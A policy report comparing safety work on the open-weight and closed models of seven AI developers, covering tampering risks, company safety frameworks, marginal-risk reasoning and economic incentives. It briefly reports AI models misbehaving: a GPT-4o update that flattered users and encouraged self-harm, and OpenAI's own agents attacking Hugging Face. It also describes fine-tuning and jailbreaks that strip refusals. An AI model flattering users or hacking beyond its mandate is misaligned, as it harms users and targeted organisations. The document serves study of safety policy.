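# Safety investment in open and closed models by AI developers that release both

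## What are open and closed model lines, and what can outsiders see of the safety work on each?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Seven large developers (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI) have both an open line and a closed line, usually with different names, sizes and customers. Google's Gemma models are open-weight, and its Gemini models are closed. Models of either kind can help someone do harm, and developers test them, train them to refuse some requests and publish documents about them. The question is whether developers do more of this work on their open models because they cannot take them back, or less because those models earn little.

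A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers. The model turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies these by its weights through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training starts from random weights and nudges them, over trillions of pieces of text, until the model predicts well. Nearly everything the model can do ends up in the weights, and the software that runs them is short and public, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), they fit in the combined memory of two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each.

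Developers of open-weight models usually keep back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the models from scratch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) therefore distinguish open-weight from open-source models in *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Everyday usage is looser. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE ran the headline *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters*, though Microsoft calls the model open-weight in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision and the lessons of training a multimodal reasoning model*.

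### What a download allows

Someone with the file can run the model offline for as long as their hardware lasts, without sending their data elsewhere. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training for a while on a small set of new examples. This costs far less than the original training. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* describes how Jacaranda Health fine-tuned Google's open medical model to make its text-message service for mothers in Tanzania work in local languages.

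The same procedure removes refusals. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Their survey, by researchers from universities, safety organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the damage. A developer can publish a hosted service's filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them out.

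People can also get around the safeguards on closed models. Some find prompts that bypass the model's training (jailbreaks). Others use the fine-tuning services that some developers sell, as several of the tampering experiments cited by Casper and colleagues did. But the developer of a closed model can see the traffic, close accounts, and change the model quickly.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer withdraw those copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside evaluations found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish weights. OpenAI cannot do the same for those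 copies. Google was able to drop the closed Gemini 4 Argon from its app about seven weeks after launch, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). By then, its Gemma models had passed one billion downloads, according to Farabet and Lacombe's *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026). That number overstates the spread, because some users download a model more than once and some copies are deleted, but even a small fraction of that many copies would be impossible to recall.

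Microsoft's Edge browser falls between open and closed. It runs a small model on the user's own computer, and in November 2026 Microsoft replaced that model, Phi-4-mini, with a newer one (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). Microsoft controls which model its browser uses, but not the copies of Phi-4-mini that people had downloaded for themselves.

### The stages of safety work

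Safety work on a model has seven stages, in rough chronological order. Training-data filtering and safety post-training affect the weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets their effects. Capability tests and outside review don't change the weights, but their results can determine whether the developer releases them. Server-side safeguards, monitoring and repair remain with the developer and aren't included in the download.

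Filtering means removing documents, such as texts on dangerous pathogens, before the main training run so that the model never learns what they contain. This probably holds up best against a hostile downloader, who then has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just unlocking it. Casper and colleagues report that two 2025 studies, by Chen and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues, greatly reduced models' knowledge of such topics this way. O'Brien's filter used less than 1% of the training computation but threw out many harmless documents. Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. So far, filtering seems to work better for removing a whole scientific field than for changing an attitude, such as toxicity or willingness to refuse.

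After the main training run, the developer trains the model further to decline harmful requests and behave safely. This safety post-training changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the model and runs it unmodified also gets the refusals. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removing them laborious for a determined downloader.

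Capability tests measure how much a model could help with, say, a cyberattack. Many developers tie them to a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what must happen when a model reaches a threshold. Users can alter an open-weight model, so testing only the released version isn't enough. The appropriate test is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer retrains its own model as someone trying to misuse it might and measures how dangerous it becomes. Some models aren't tested in a given domain and instead receive a rating inferred from that of a stronger model by the same developer.

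Outside reviewers (government institutes, contractors, academics) can also look at a model before release. After release, anyone can study an open-weight model down to its internals, while outsiders studying a closed model depend on the access the developer grants. Casper and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible by releasing R1.

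Server-side safeguards are protections outside the weights, such as filters on prompts and answers, rules on who may use the model, and account bans. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, and rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity under its own framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI can choose the customers because it holds the weights. Twelve days later, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it also tightened its limits on cybersecurity requests to the general model, according to Inc. Russia. Companies that host an open-weight model may apply some of these safeguards. Together AI and Fireworks AI, among others, offer Muse Spark Open as an online service and could add filters, but Meta doesn't run those filters, and users who dislike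 them can switch hosts or download the model.

Developers also have little ability to monitor or repair an open model after release. They can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guideline from July 2025, takes this into account. Özcan and colleagues explain that it steers developers of open-weight models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Meta did roughly this with Muse Spark, whether or not safety was the reason. It hosted the model from April 2026 and released an open-weight version in October.

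These differences make safety effort hard to compare. A closed model needs filters on every request and people to investigate abuse for as long as it is sold, so its safety costs grow with use. Nearly all safety spending on an open-weight model comes before release. A developer could therefore spend more on the open model's safety before release and still spend far less on it over the two models' lifetimes.

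### The seven developers' lines

| Developer | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4 (April 2026; 12B version 3 June 2026); CellGemma (1 December 2026) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November 2026), Hydrogen (12 November 2026), Neon (18 November 2026) |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November 2026) |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B (4 March 2026); Aion Instruct (19 November 2026) | MAI-Thinking-1 (Build conference, 2026); MAI Code 2 (17 November 2026) |
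| Meta | Muse Spark Open (15 October 2026) | Muse Spark (April 2026; since updated to 1.2) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (February 2026) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025) |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) |
| xAI | Grok 2 (weights August 2025) | Grok 4 (July 2025) |

The first four rows go up to early December 2026. The entries for Alibaba, Mistral and xAI are reference points rather than the newest models. These companies release often, and a later section covers their model lines.

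Google's open line moves more slowly than its closed one. Google added a laptop-sized version of Gemma 4 in June (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). In December, Gemma 4 was still the base for new work, including CellGemma, which predicts how human cells respond to drugs (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Google Introduces CellGemma, A Specialised Open AI Model For Predicting Cellular Responses*). On the closed side, the term flagship, meaning a developer's most capable model on general or restricted release, needs care. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called Carbon Google's strongest model on 28 October, but three weeks later the cheaper Neon scored 61 to Carbon's 60 on one composite index.

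OpenAI's open entry is the oldest of the four. The releases OpenAI lists between 22 September and 4 November 2026 are all products it hosts. Meta released the first Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, as Axios reported that month in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*.

Microsoft offers its models on terms that fall between open and closed. It presented its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, at its Build conference as a model that customers could fine-tune through its cloud, according to The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026). In November it offered to license the weights of its models to customers who want to customise them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. A licensed customer can do much of what a downloader can, but Microsoft knows who that customer is and has a contract with them. This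 report counts these models as closed because the public cannot download them.

### Why nobody outside can compare the spending

Budgets, staff or computing time would be the most direct way to compare the care a company takes over its two lines. We have no such figure split by line for any of the seven companies, though a securities filing or an annual report could still contain one. Microsoft comes closest to providing an account. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that prerelease review and red teaming, in which staff attack a system to find its faults, covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024 and every release of Phi, its open line. The report also states that seven learning sessions on responsible AI drew 6,798 attendees that year, but it gives no such number for Phi or for the hosted models. Both lines are therefore reviewed, but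 an outsider could not tell if, for example, a Phi review took two days and a flagship review took two months.

Casper and colleagues found that model cards, which describe a model, its tests and its limits, often leave out how much data the developer filtered or how much computing the filtering took. Özcan and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot verify that a company follows its safety framework, or that the framework works.

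Even a company willing to publish its safety spending on each line would have to decide what to count, because the two lines share underlying work. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page presents the open models as products of the research behind the closed Gemini 3, and Muse Spark Open is a version of a closed model. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends 100 on safety data and test methods for its closed flagship, then 10 more to adapt them for an open model derived from the flagship. It could honestly report safety spending on the open model as 10 if it counts only the added work, 110 if it counts everything the open model benefits from, or 60 if it splits the shared 100 evenly between the two models.

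Outsiders are left with five substitutes that they can at least partly observe: the tests a developer ran, the outside reviewers it brought in, the safety training it added, how long it delayed a release, and the documents it published.

Tests are the most informative of the five, provided one looks at what kind they are and not how many there are. Adversarial fine-tuning takes computing time and specialists, so a developer that reports it has certainly put resources into safety testing. An inferred rating takes almost no work, yet it can fill the same row in a similar summary table. The number of tests also doesn't show how hard the testers tried.

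The names of outside reviewers show that someone without a stake in the launch looked at the model. They are a poor guide to how much the developer spent, since a government institute may pay for its own work, and a developer can name the same reviewer whether it bought a short review or a long one.

Added safety training is the closest thing outsiders can see to actual spending on the model itself. Meta states that Muse Spark Open received additional safety post-training because its weights are open. Such statements are rarely more direct, but Meta gives no amount. Even a large amount would not be strong evidence of protection if a filter that takes under 1% of the training computation can do more against tampering than long refusal training that a downloader can reverse.

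Outsiders can see release delays because the dates are public. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The dates don't show whether the thirteen days were needed for testing, engineering or marketing. A delay can lose sales without any extra safety work being done. Outsiders learn more when the developer gives the reason for a delay and then publishes what it did in the meantime.

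Documentation is the easiest evidence of safety work to compare and the easiest to misread, because a developer can do thorough work and write little about it, or the reverse. Documentation may also be incomplete at release. Meta released Muse Spark Open with a model card and promised the full evaluation report for later. The exact wording matters too. Google DeepMind says that Gemma 4 models go through the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary models. This concerns the security of its systems and leaves open whether Gemma gets the same tests for dangerous capabilities as Gemini.

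## Does an irreversible release give a developer reason to spend more on safety, or less?

Outsiders cannot see developers' safety budgets, so this section considers what a self-interested developer would spend. An irreversible release probably gives it reason to do more safety work before release, but the economics of open models give it reason to do much less afterwards. The strength of each reason depends on a few quantities.

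Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that lets people do harm at a rate of h a month. If the model is closed, the developer notices the flaw after t months and fixes it. If the model is open-weight, copies stay in use for T months, possibly for many years. Either way, the developer bears only a share s of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. Extra safety work that lowers the chance of the flaw by p is therefore worth p × h × t × s to the developer for a closed model and p × h × T × s for an open one. T is far larger than t, so if the other quantities were the same for both models, the developer would have reason to do more safety work on the open one before release. People who expect open models to get less work are in effect claiming that p, h or s is much smaller for them.

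### Reasons to spend more

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the argument from irreversibility about the company's own models. A developer that cannot repair or recall a model has to find a flaw before release or leave it uncorrected.

Testing reduces harm only if the developer is willing to hold the model back or can build in protections that hostile users can't remove after downloading it, and such protections are hard to build. A developer that has already decided to release and has no lasting protection to add gains little from testing beyond a more accurate picture of the danger. The value of safety work also depends on what other models can already do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the lack of interventions after release led OpenAI to give more weight to how much gpt-oss would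 add to existing tools. If rivals' open models already offer nearly the same help to people who want to cause harm, a careful developer can prevent little of it, however long copies of its own model circulate.

Monitoring lets the developer of a closed model catch some misuse as it happens, so it doesn't need to think of every kind in advance. The developer of an open-weight model does need to, as far as anyone can. But not seeing the misuse also helps protect that developer from blame. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for a harm. Investigators can use a closed developer's logs to connect a crime to its model, but a developer has no logs from someone who runs a modified copy offline. So s is probably smaller for open models, though a spectacular attack that investigators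 traced to a named model could do its developer great harm.

Anyone can take apart an openly released model, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this as the core economic benefit of openness. The paper argues that outsiders can check a developer's safety claims themselves, with more people and more varied methods than one company's safety team has. A developer that expects this scrutiny has reason to find the embarrassing faults first. It also has reason to leave the work to outsiders, who don't charge for it. But outsiders find faults after release, when a discovery can improve only the next model.

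The prospect of embarrassment doesn't seem to be decisive. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but the expectation of outside scrutiny didn't make them publish.

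*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also contains an argument for spending less on safety. On this view, determined adversaries can already get the capabilities of the best closed models by jailbreaking them or by training a smaller model on their outputs (distillation), so open weights add little. The argument was less convincing by the end of 2026 than it had been in February, at least for hacking, because OpenAI had begun to restrict its strongest cybersecurity model to vetted customers.

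### Reasons to spend less

Open models earn little. From May to September 2025, Nagle and Yue followed OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between many companies' models. Closed models took close to 80% of the tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan, even though OpenRouter attracts people unusually willing to use open models. The service handles only about 1% of world spending on running models, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. But Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* has a similar result from Vercel, a platform for building web applications. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for less than 4% of the spending, so customers paid a tenth or less as much per token for them as for other models. Some of the spending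 on open models goes to the company that hosts them, which may not be the developer.

Companies still release open models, so they must be getting something else out of it. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They think the other benefits come later, when the developer learns from how outsiders adapt the model and uses those lessons to build a better one that attracts more users. An incident that scared those outsiders away would reduce the developer's future business, which is a reason to spend on safety even when the open model itself earns nothing. However, Jamison and Yu call their estimates preliminary, and the same incentive gives developers reason to offer whatever outsiders want. The thousands of uncensored variants on Hugging Face suggest that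 some want models that refuse less.

A developer that gives a model away also has no paying customers to protect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to handle bookings. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider pays nothing directly. The provider still has a reason to make the model safer, because safety saves the agencies money and the provider captures part of that saving when it bargains over the access fee. Its share depends on its bargaining power, φ, which ranges from 0 to 1. As φ falls towards 0, the provider's best choice falls to no added safety training.

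Free weights leave no fee to bargain over, so they seem to be the case where φ is 0. This extension is only suggestive, because Tsoy leaves open-weight models to later work and excludes catastrophic risks. In the same model, however, the agencies make up much of the shortfall, because each one adds safety training until more would no longer be worthwhile, however much the provider did. This largely answers the worry about toxicity or bad advice, although many firms waste effort repeating work the provider could have done once. It doesn't answer the worry about deliberate misuse, because someone who downloads a model to write malware doesn't want to add safety training.

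In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI hands over part of the responsibility for safety by telling companies that build on the models that they may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. This is reasonable advice, but a developer may do less if it knows someone else must do more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen. In the paper, a creator builds a general model, a specialist adapts it, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product. A regulator then sets a minimum safety level for the specialist only, slightly below the level the two would have reached by themselves. Because the specialist must meet the minimum whatever the creator does, the creator can cut its own safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The product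 ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule.

Tsoy finds no such backfire, and attributes the difference to the cost function in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its lack of competition among the specialists. The backfire may therefore depend on those assumptions. In both models, though, the creator invests because it receives a share of the revenue, and it has no reason to invest when that share is zero.

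The law could make s larger again. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the EU's product liability directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but applies in full when a company distributes an open-weight model as part of a commercial offering or builds it into a product that earns money. A developer that also sells hosting for its own open models may therefore face claims that a developer that only uploads the model would avoid.

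Open models are also usually weaker than their developer's best closed model, which lowers h. This is partly deliberate. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said in October 2026 that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Zuckerberg had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make opening a model unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). But a company with no safety concerns might behave the same way, so outsiders can't tell whether a weak open model reflects caution or commercial interest. Habibi, cited by Jamison and Yu, found that the incentive to open a model may decline as its quality nears the frontier, presumably because there is more to sell.

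An open model that is weaker than its developer's flagship may still be dangerous. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. If a closed model needs filters today because of what it can do in biology, an open model might be able to do the same next year, and its users could switch off any filters.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open models as often less safe than closed ones because many are research artifacts and not finished products. That explanation fits a university's model better than one that a large company promotes for business use.

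### A worked example with invented numbers

The last reason to spend less is that an open model has almost no running costs for safety. The example below uses invented numbers in arbitrary units to show how much that can matter.

| Safety work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard tests before release | 10 | 10 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning before release | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring, 2 a month for 24 months | 48 | 0 |
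| Total | 58 | 15 |

Before release, the open model gets 15 units of safety work and the closed model gets 10. The closed model's total overtakes the open model's after two and a half months, and over two years the open model gets about a quarter as much work as the closed one. Someone who read only the release-day documents could therefore correctly report that the developer takes more care over its open model, although two years of accounts would support the opposite conclusion.

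The comparison of spending before release is less robust than the comparison of lifetime spending. If the open model is a smaller version of a closed one that the developer has already tested, the standard tests might cost 2 instead of 10. The developer would then spend 7 on the open model before release, including the fine-tuning test, compared with 10 on the closed model. The lifetime gap would remain under almost any reasonable change to the figures, because monitoring makes up most of the closed model's total.

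The zero in the monitoring row is partly a choice. A developer could pay people to trace how modified copies spread, or fund outside researchers to keep testing the model. It could also fund tools for tracking the real uses of open-weight models, which Casper and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems. Hosts may also run their own filters, in which case they pay for some of the missing 48.

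### Wide distribution as a protection

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disputes that holding back a capable model is the safe choice. He made his case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026, the day Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a small open model that runs on a personal computer. He thinks the danger comes from an imbalance of power. He argues that one person with sole access to a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to harden every system, leaving all of them more secure than today. He also expects police and armed forces to get more out of the same models than criminals, because they would have more computing power, and sometimes to have better models. He considers it most dangerous for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

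Under this argument, delaying a release is itself a risk. Zuckerberg writes that any policy that slows American releases, even by a month, could add significant risk to American leadership, though he accepts that a lab with a longer lead might be right to spend more time on new risks. He doesn't argue against testing, but a developer that accepts his reasoning will see the delay from a month of extra testing as a risk to safety as well as to revenue, and will probably do less of it.

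Hacking is Zuckerberg's best example, but it depends on timing, because a new open model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day and defenders may need months to repair old systems. He seems to accept this, since he proposes that labs give the government unfinished models so that engineers can secure critical systems early. He also argues that open-source software has proved more secure because more people find its faults and users can easily upgrade. The comparison works less well for a model's refusals, because someone using a model to plan an attack wants to keep the old version, while a web server's operator is hurt by the fault and wants it fixed.

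Zuckerberg is more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that there are few precedents for judging the danger, that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades without this often becoming a serious problem, and that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". That policy could work for a closed model, but a developer of open-weight models could change only later releases. Casey Newton similarly objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm that allows no second try, such as an engineered pandemic.

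Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that the policy proposals match Meta's commercial interests. The news agency AFP also judges that flexible American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, in Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). That does not make the proposals wrong. In Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026), Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that shared access to open AI helps people defend things like voting systems, but wants many suppliers and not only Meta. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, is harsher in the same article. He asks how anyone could expect to control far more capable systems when current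 models, including Meta's, have already hacked other companies.

Before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, Petropoulos and colleagues had raised a different problem, which is that each developer decides alone whether to release a model, with no shared standard to guide it. In their longer report, Özcan and colleagues explain that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another can publish a similar one with minimal evaluation. This weakens the incentive to be careful, because a careful developer pays for its tests in full but prevents very little if a rival openly releases an equally capable model without them.

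Zuckerberg partly agrees. He writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta is giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. He encourages other labs to do something similar and would like an industry-wide version. For now, Meta's board approves Meta's criteria, and he describes the company as founder-controlled.

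### Four predictions

If these arguments describe real motives, they should leave traces in what the companies do and publish.

- Open models should get extra tests before release, above all adversarial fine-tuning, that the same developer's closed models don't get. This prediction says the most about motives, because a developer guided only by revenue would do the opposite. An open model that got the same tests as its closed sibling, or fewer, would count against the argument from irreversibility.
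- Open models should get less work in total over their lives. The cost structure alone nearly guarantees this, so confirming it would reveal little about what a company cares about. Substantial work on an open model long after its release would be a surprise, and more informative.
- The weaker an open model is, the less work it should get. The comparison here is between open models from one developer. Small ones should tend to get refusal tests and inferred ratings, and larger ones direct tests of dangerous capabilities.
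- Work should increase when an open model approaches the developer's own flagship, because there is then no much stronger model from which to infer a rating, and the company has more to lose if something goes wrong. Such cases will be rare if companies avoid opening their best models. They are also easy to confuse with the effect of capability itself, since a model close to the flagship is usually a strong one. The useful cases are companies whose flagship is well behind the frontier: if they open it and test it no more than their smaller models, absolute capability is probably what drives the work.

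## Which models do company frameworks and the law cover?

Company frameworks and AI laws both select models for testing mainly by how powerful they are, and much less by whether anyone can download them. Most open models are smaller than their developer's flagship, so many never reach the threshold for the strictest duties. The prediction that weaker open models get less safety work therefore follows partly from the rules themselves.

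A rule can measure a model's power by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance, or by what the finished model does, which is closer to the actual danger but requires testing. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, uses both. Microsoft first screens a model on general benchmarks, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, if the model falls under the frontier provisions of the EU, California or New York laws, or if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Only a model with frontier-level results gets a deeper assessment, in which testers check whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks, among other dangers, and rate each danger low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must bring a high or critical rating down to medium before it releases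 the model.

Microsoft says it doesn't want to burden less capable models, many of which it builds for speed and efficiency. Its open Phi models fit that description. They still go through the company's ordinary review, but may not be tested for catastrophic misuse. Screening models by general ability is reasonable as long as it predicts dangerous ability. It would fail for a small model trained heavily on virology, for example, that did badly at everything else. Microsoft seems to recognize this weakness, since it intends to move the first screen towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

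### What the four frameworks ask of an open model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers any deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level for which OpenAI doesn't yet have adequate safeguards. One of its examples is a change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights. OpenAI also commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a system rated "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

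OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still applied the existing thresholds on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the need for new safeguards to its own agents' attack on Hugging Face and to signs that its unreleased Astra model was dangerously good at hacking. The pressure for a rewrite therefore came from closed models inside the laboratory, so the new version may change little for open releases.

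Meta has renamed its framework twice in 2026. In April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a version that applies to all its frontier deployments, whether open, closed or available only through a controlled interface. Meta promised to evaluate models before and after adding safeguards. The framework itself, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It may not cover smaller open models, since they may not count as "frontier".

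By October the document had become the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met the framework's thresholds for release in an evaluation of the most severe risks. It didn't say whether the model met them with its safeguards in place or removed, which could decide the result. In its July *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta had rated an earlier closed version "high risk" before mitigations, then released it because several layers of protection reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Some of those layers would normally run on Meta's servers, where they can't protect a downloaded copy. In August Meta planned to open the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. If the open model's underlying abilities were also "high", its release would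 have to depend on safeguards that still work after a download, or on a different threshold.

Microsoft's framework has the same difficulty, though Microsoft doesn't say so. It mentions open-weight models only as a baseline for comparison. It requires encrypted weights and restricted access for a model rated high, so Microsoft could publish the weights only if mitigations lowered the rating. But of the mitigations Microsoft lists, monitoring and gradual release to trusted users don't work once the weights are public, and anyone who downloads the weights can train away the refusals. Microsoft includes fine-tuning among the ways its testers should draw out a model's full abilities, and it repeats the deeper assessment when users become able to fine-tune a model it has already assessed. Read strictly, the framework would therefore bar an open release of any model with a high rating. Phi is probably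 too weak for the question to have come up.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google mainly tests its most powerful models, and gives them additional tools so that the results don't understate what users could build. This is a weaker test than adversarial fine-tuning. The framework's protections are security for the weights and limits on deployment, and neither would do much if Google released a model that had reached one of these levels as a Gemma download. To be consistent with the framework, Google could keep such a model closed, or show before releasing a model that it hadn't reached the level.

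All four frameworks also leave out many harms. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's rules apply only to threats that someone has named in advance and can measure. OpenAI reserves them for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the frameworks tracks synthetic child abuse imagery, one of the best-documented misuses of open-weight models. Companies handle it through ordinary safety training and policies, so framework results reveal little about it.

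### Marginal risk and the least careful developer

Once a developer knows what its open model can do, it usually assesses the marginal risk, the difference between the danger if it releases the model and the danger if it doesn't. This difference is small when other tools already offer the same help, even if the model is dangerous in absolute terms.

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the "High" level in biology or hacking (the absolute question) and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (the marginal question). It answered no to both. For the marginal question, it compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models as their developers had released them, and on most of the evaluations at least one of the others came close. This comparison was fairly strict, because an attacker could fine-tune the other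 models too. Since gpt-oss passed both tests, the decision to release it doesn't show which test OpenAI would have followed if the results had conflicted.

In some frameworks, comparison with existing models and tools affects a model's risk rating. Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework set thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched a dangerous rival might never count as unique. Microsoft's assessors may consider how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, when they decide its risk level.

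The objection is that if every developer measures itself against the strongest open model available, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Suppose developers could score danger from 0 to 100, the most dangerous open model stands at 40, and everyone treats an increase of 5 or less as insignificant. After ten releases, each 5 points above the last, open models stand at 90, and no developer has judged its own increase significant. A reckless developer could raise the level faster by publishing a model at 80 without testing it. Every careful competitor could then release a model at 85 and still judge the increase insignificant.

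The most capable open models come largely from companies that the American frameworks don't bind. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Chinese startups were leading in open-weight models, with several rivalling top American systems. Companies that have a framework don't always publish assessments against it. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing one. The baseline can therefore rise without anyone measuring it.

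The counterargument is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already public, and it deprives honest users of a tool. Google DeepMind similarly acknowledges in its framework that one laboratory's strong security against theft has much less social value if the others don't match it. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Reuters reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

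How good this reply is depends on what "equal" means. Two models with the same biology score may differ greatly in how many people can use them. OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b to run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs as little as 16 gigabytes. A rival with the same score that needs a rack of servers is less useful to an amateur. A release can also add risk by giving attackers a second model with different weaknesses, or one with better tools and support. Developers usually compare test scores, which don't measure any of these differences.

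The objection and the reply can both be right. The marginal comparison is sensible for a single release decision, but if every developer follows it as a rule, the permitted level of danger can keep rising indefinitely. An absolute limit that applies whatever competitors do would prevent this, though it would sometimes mean withholding a model to little effect.

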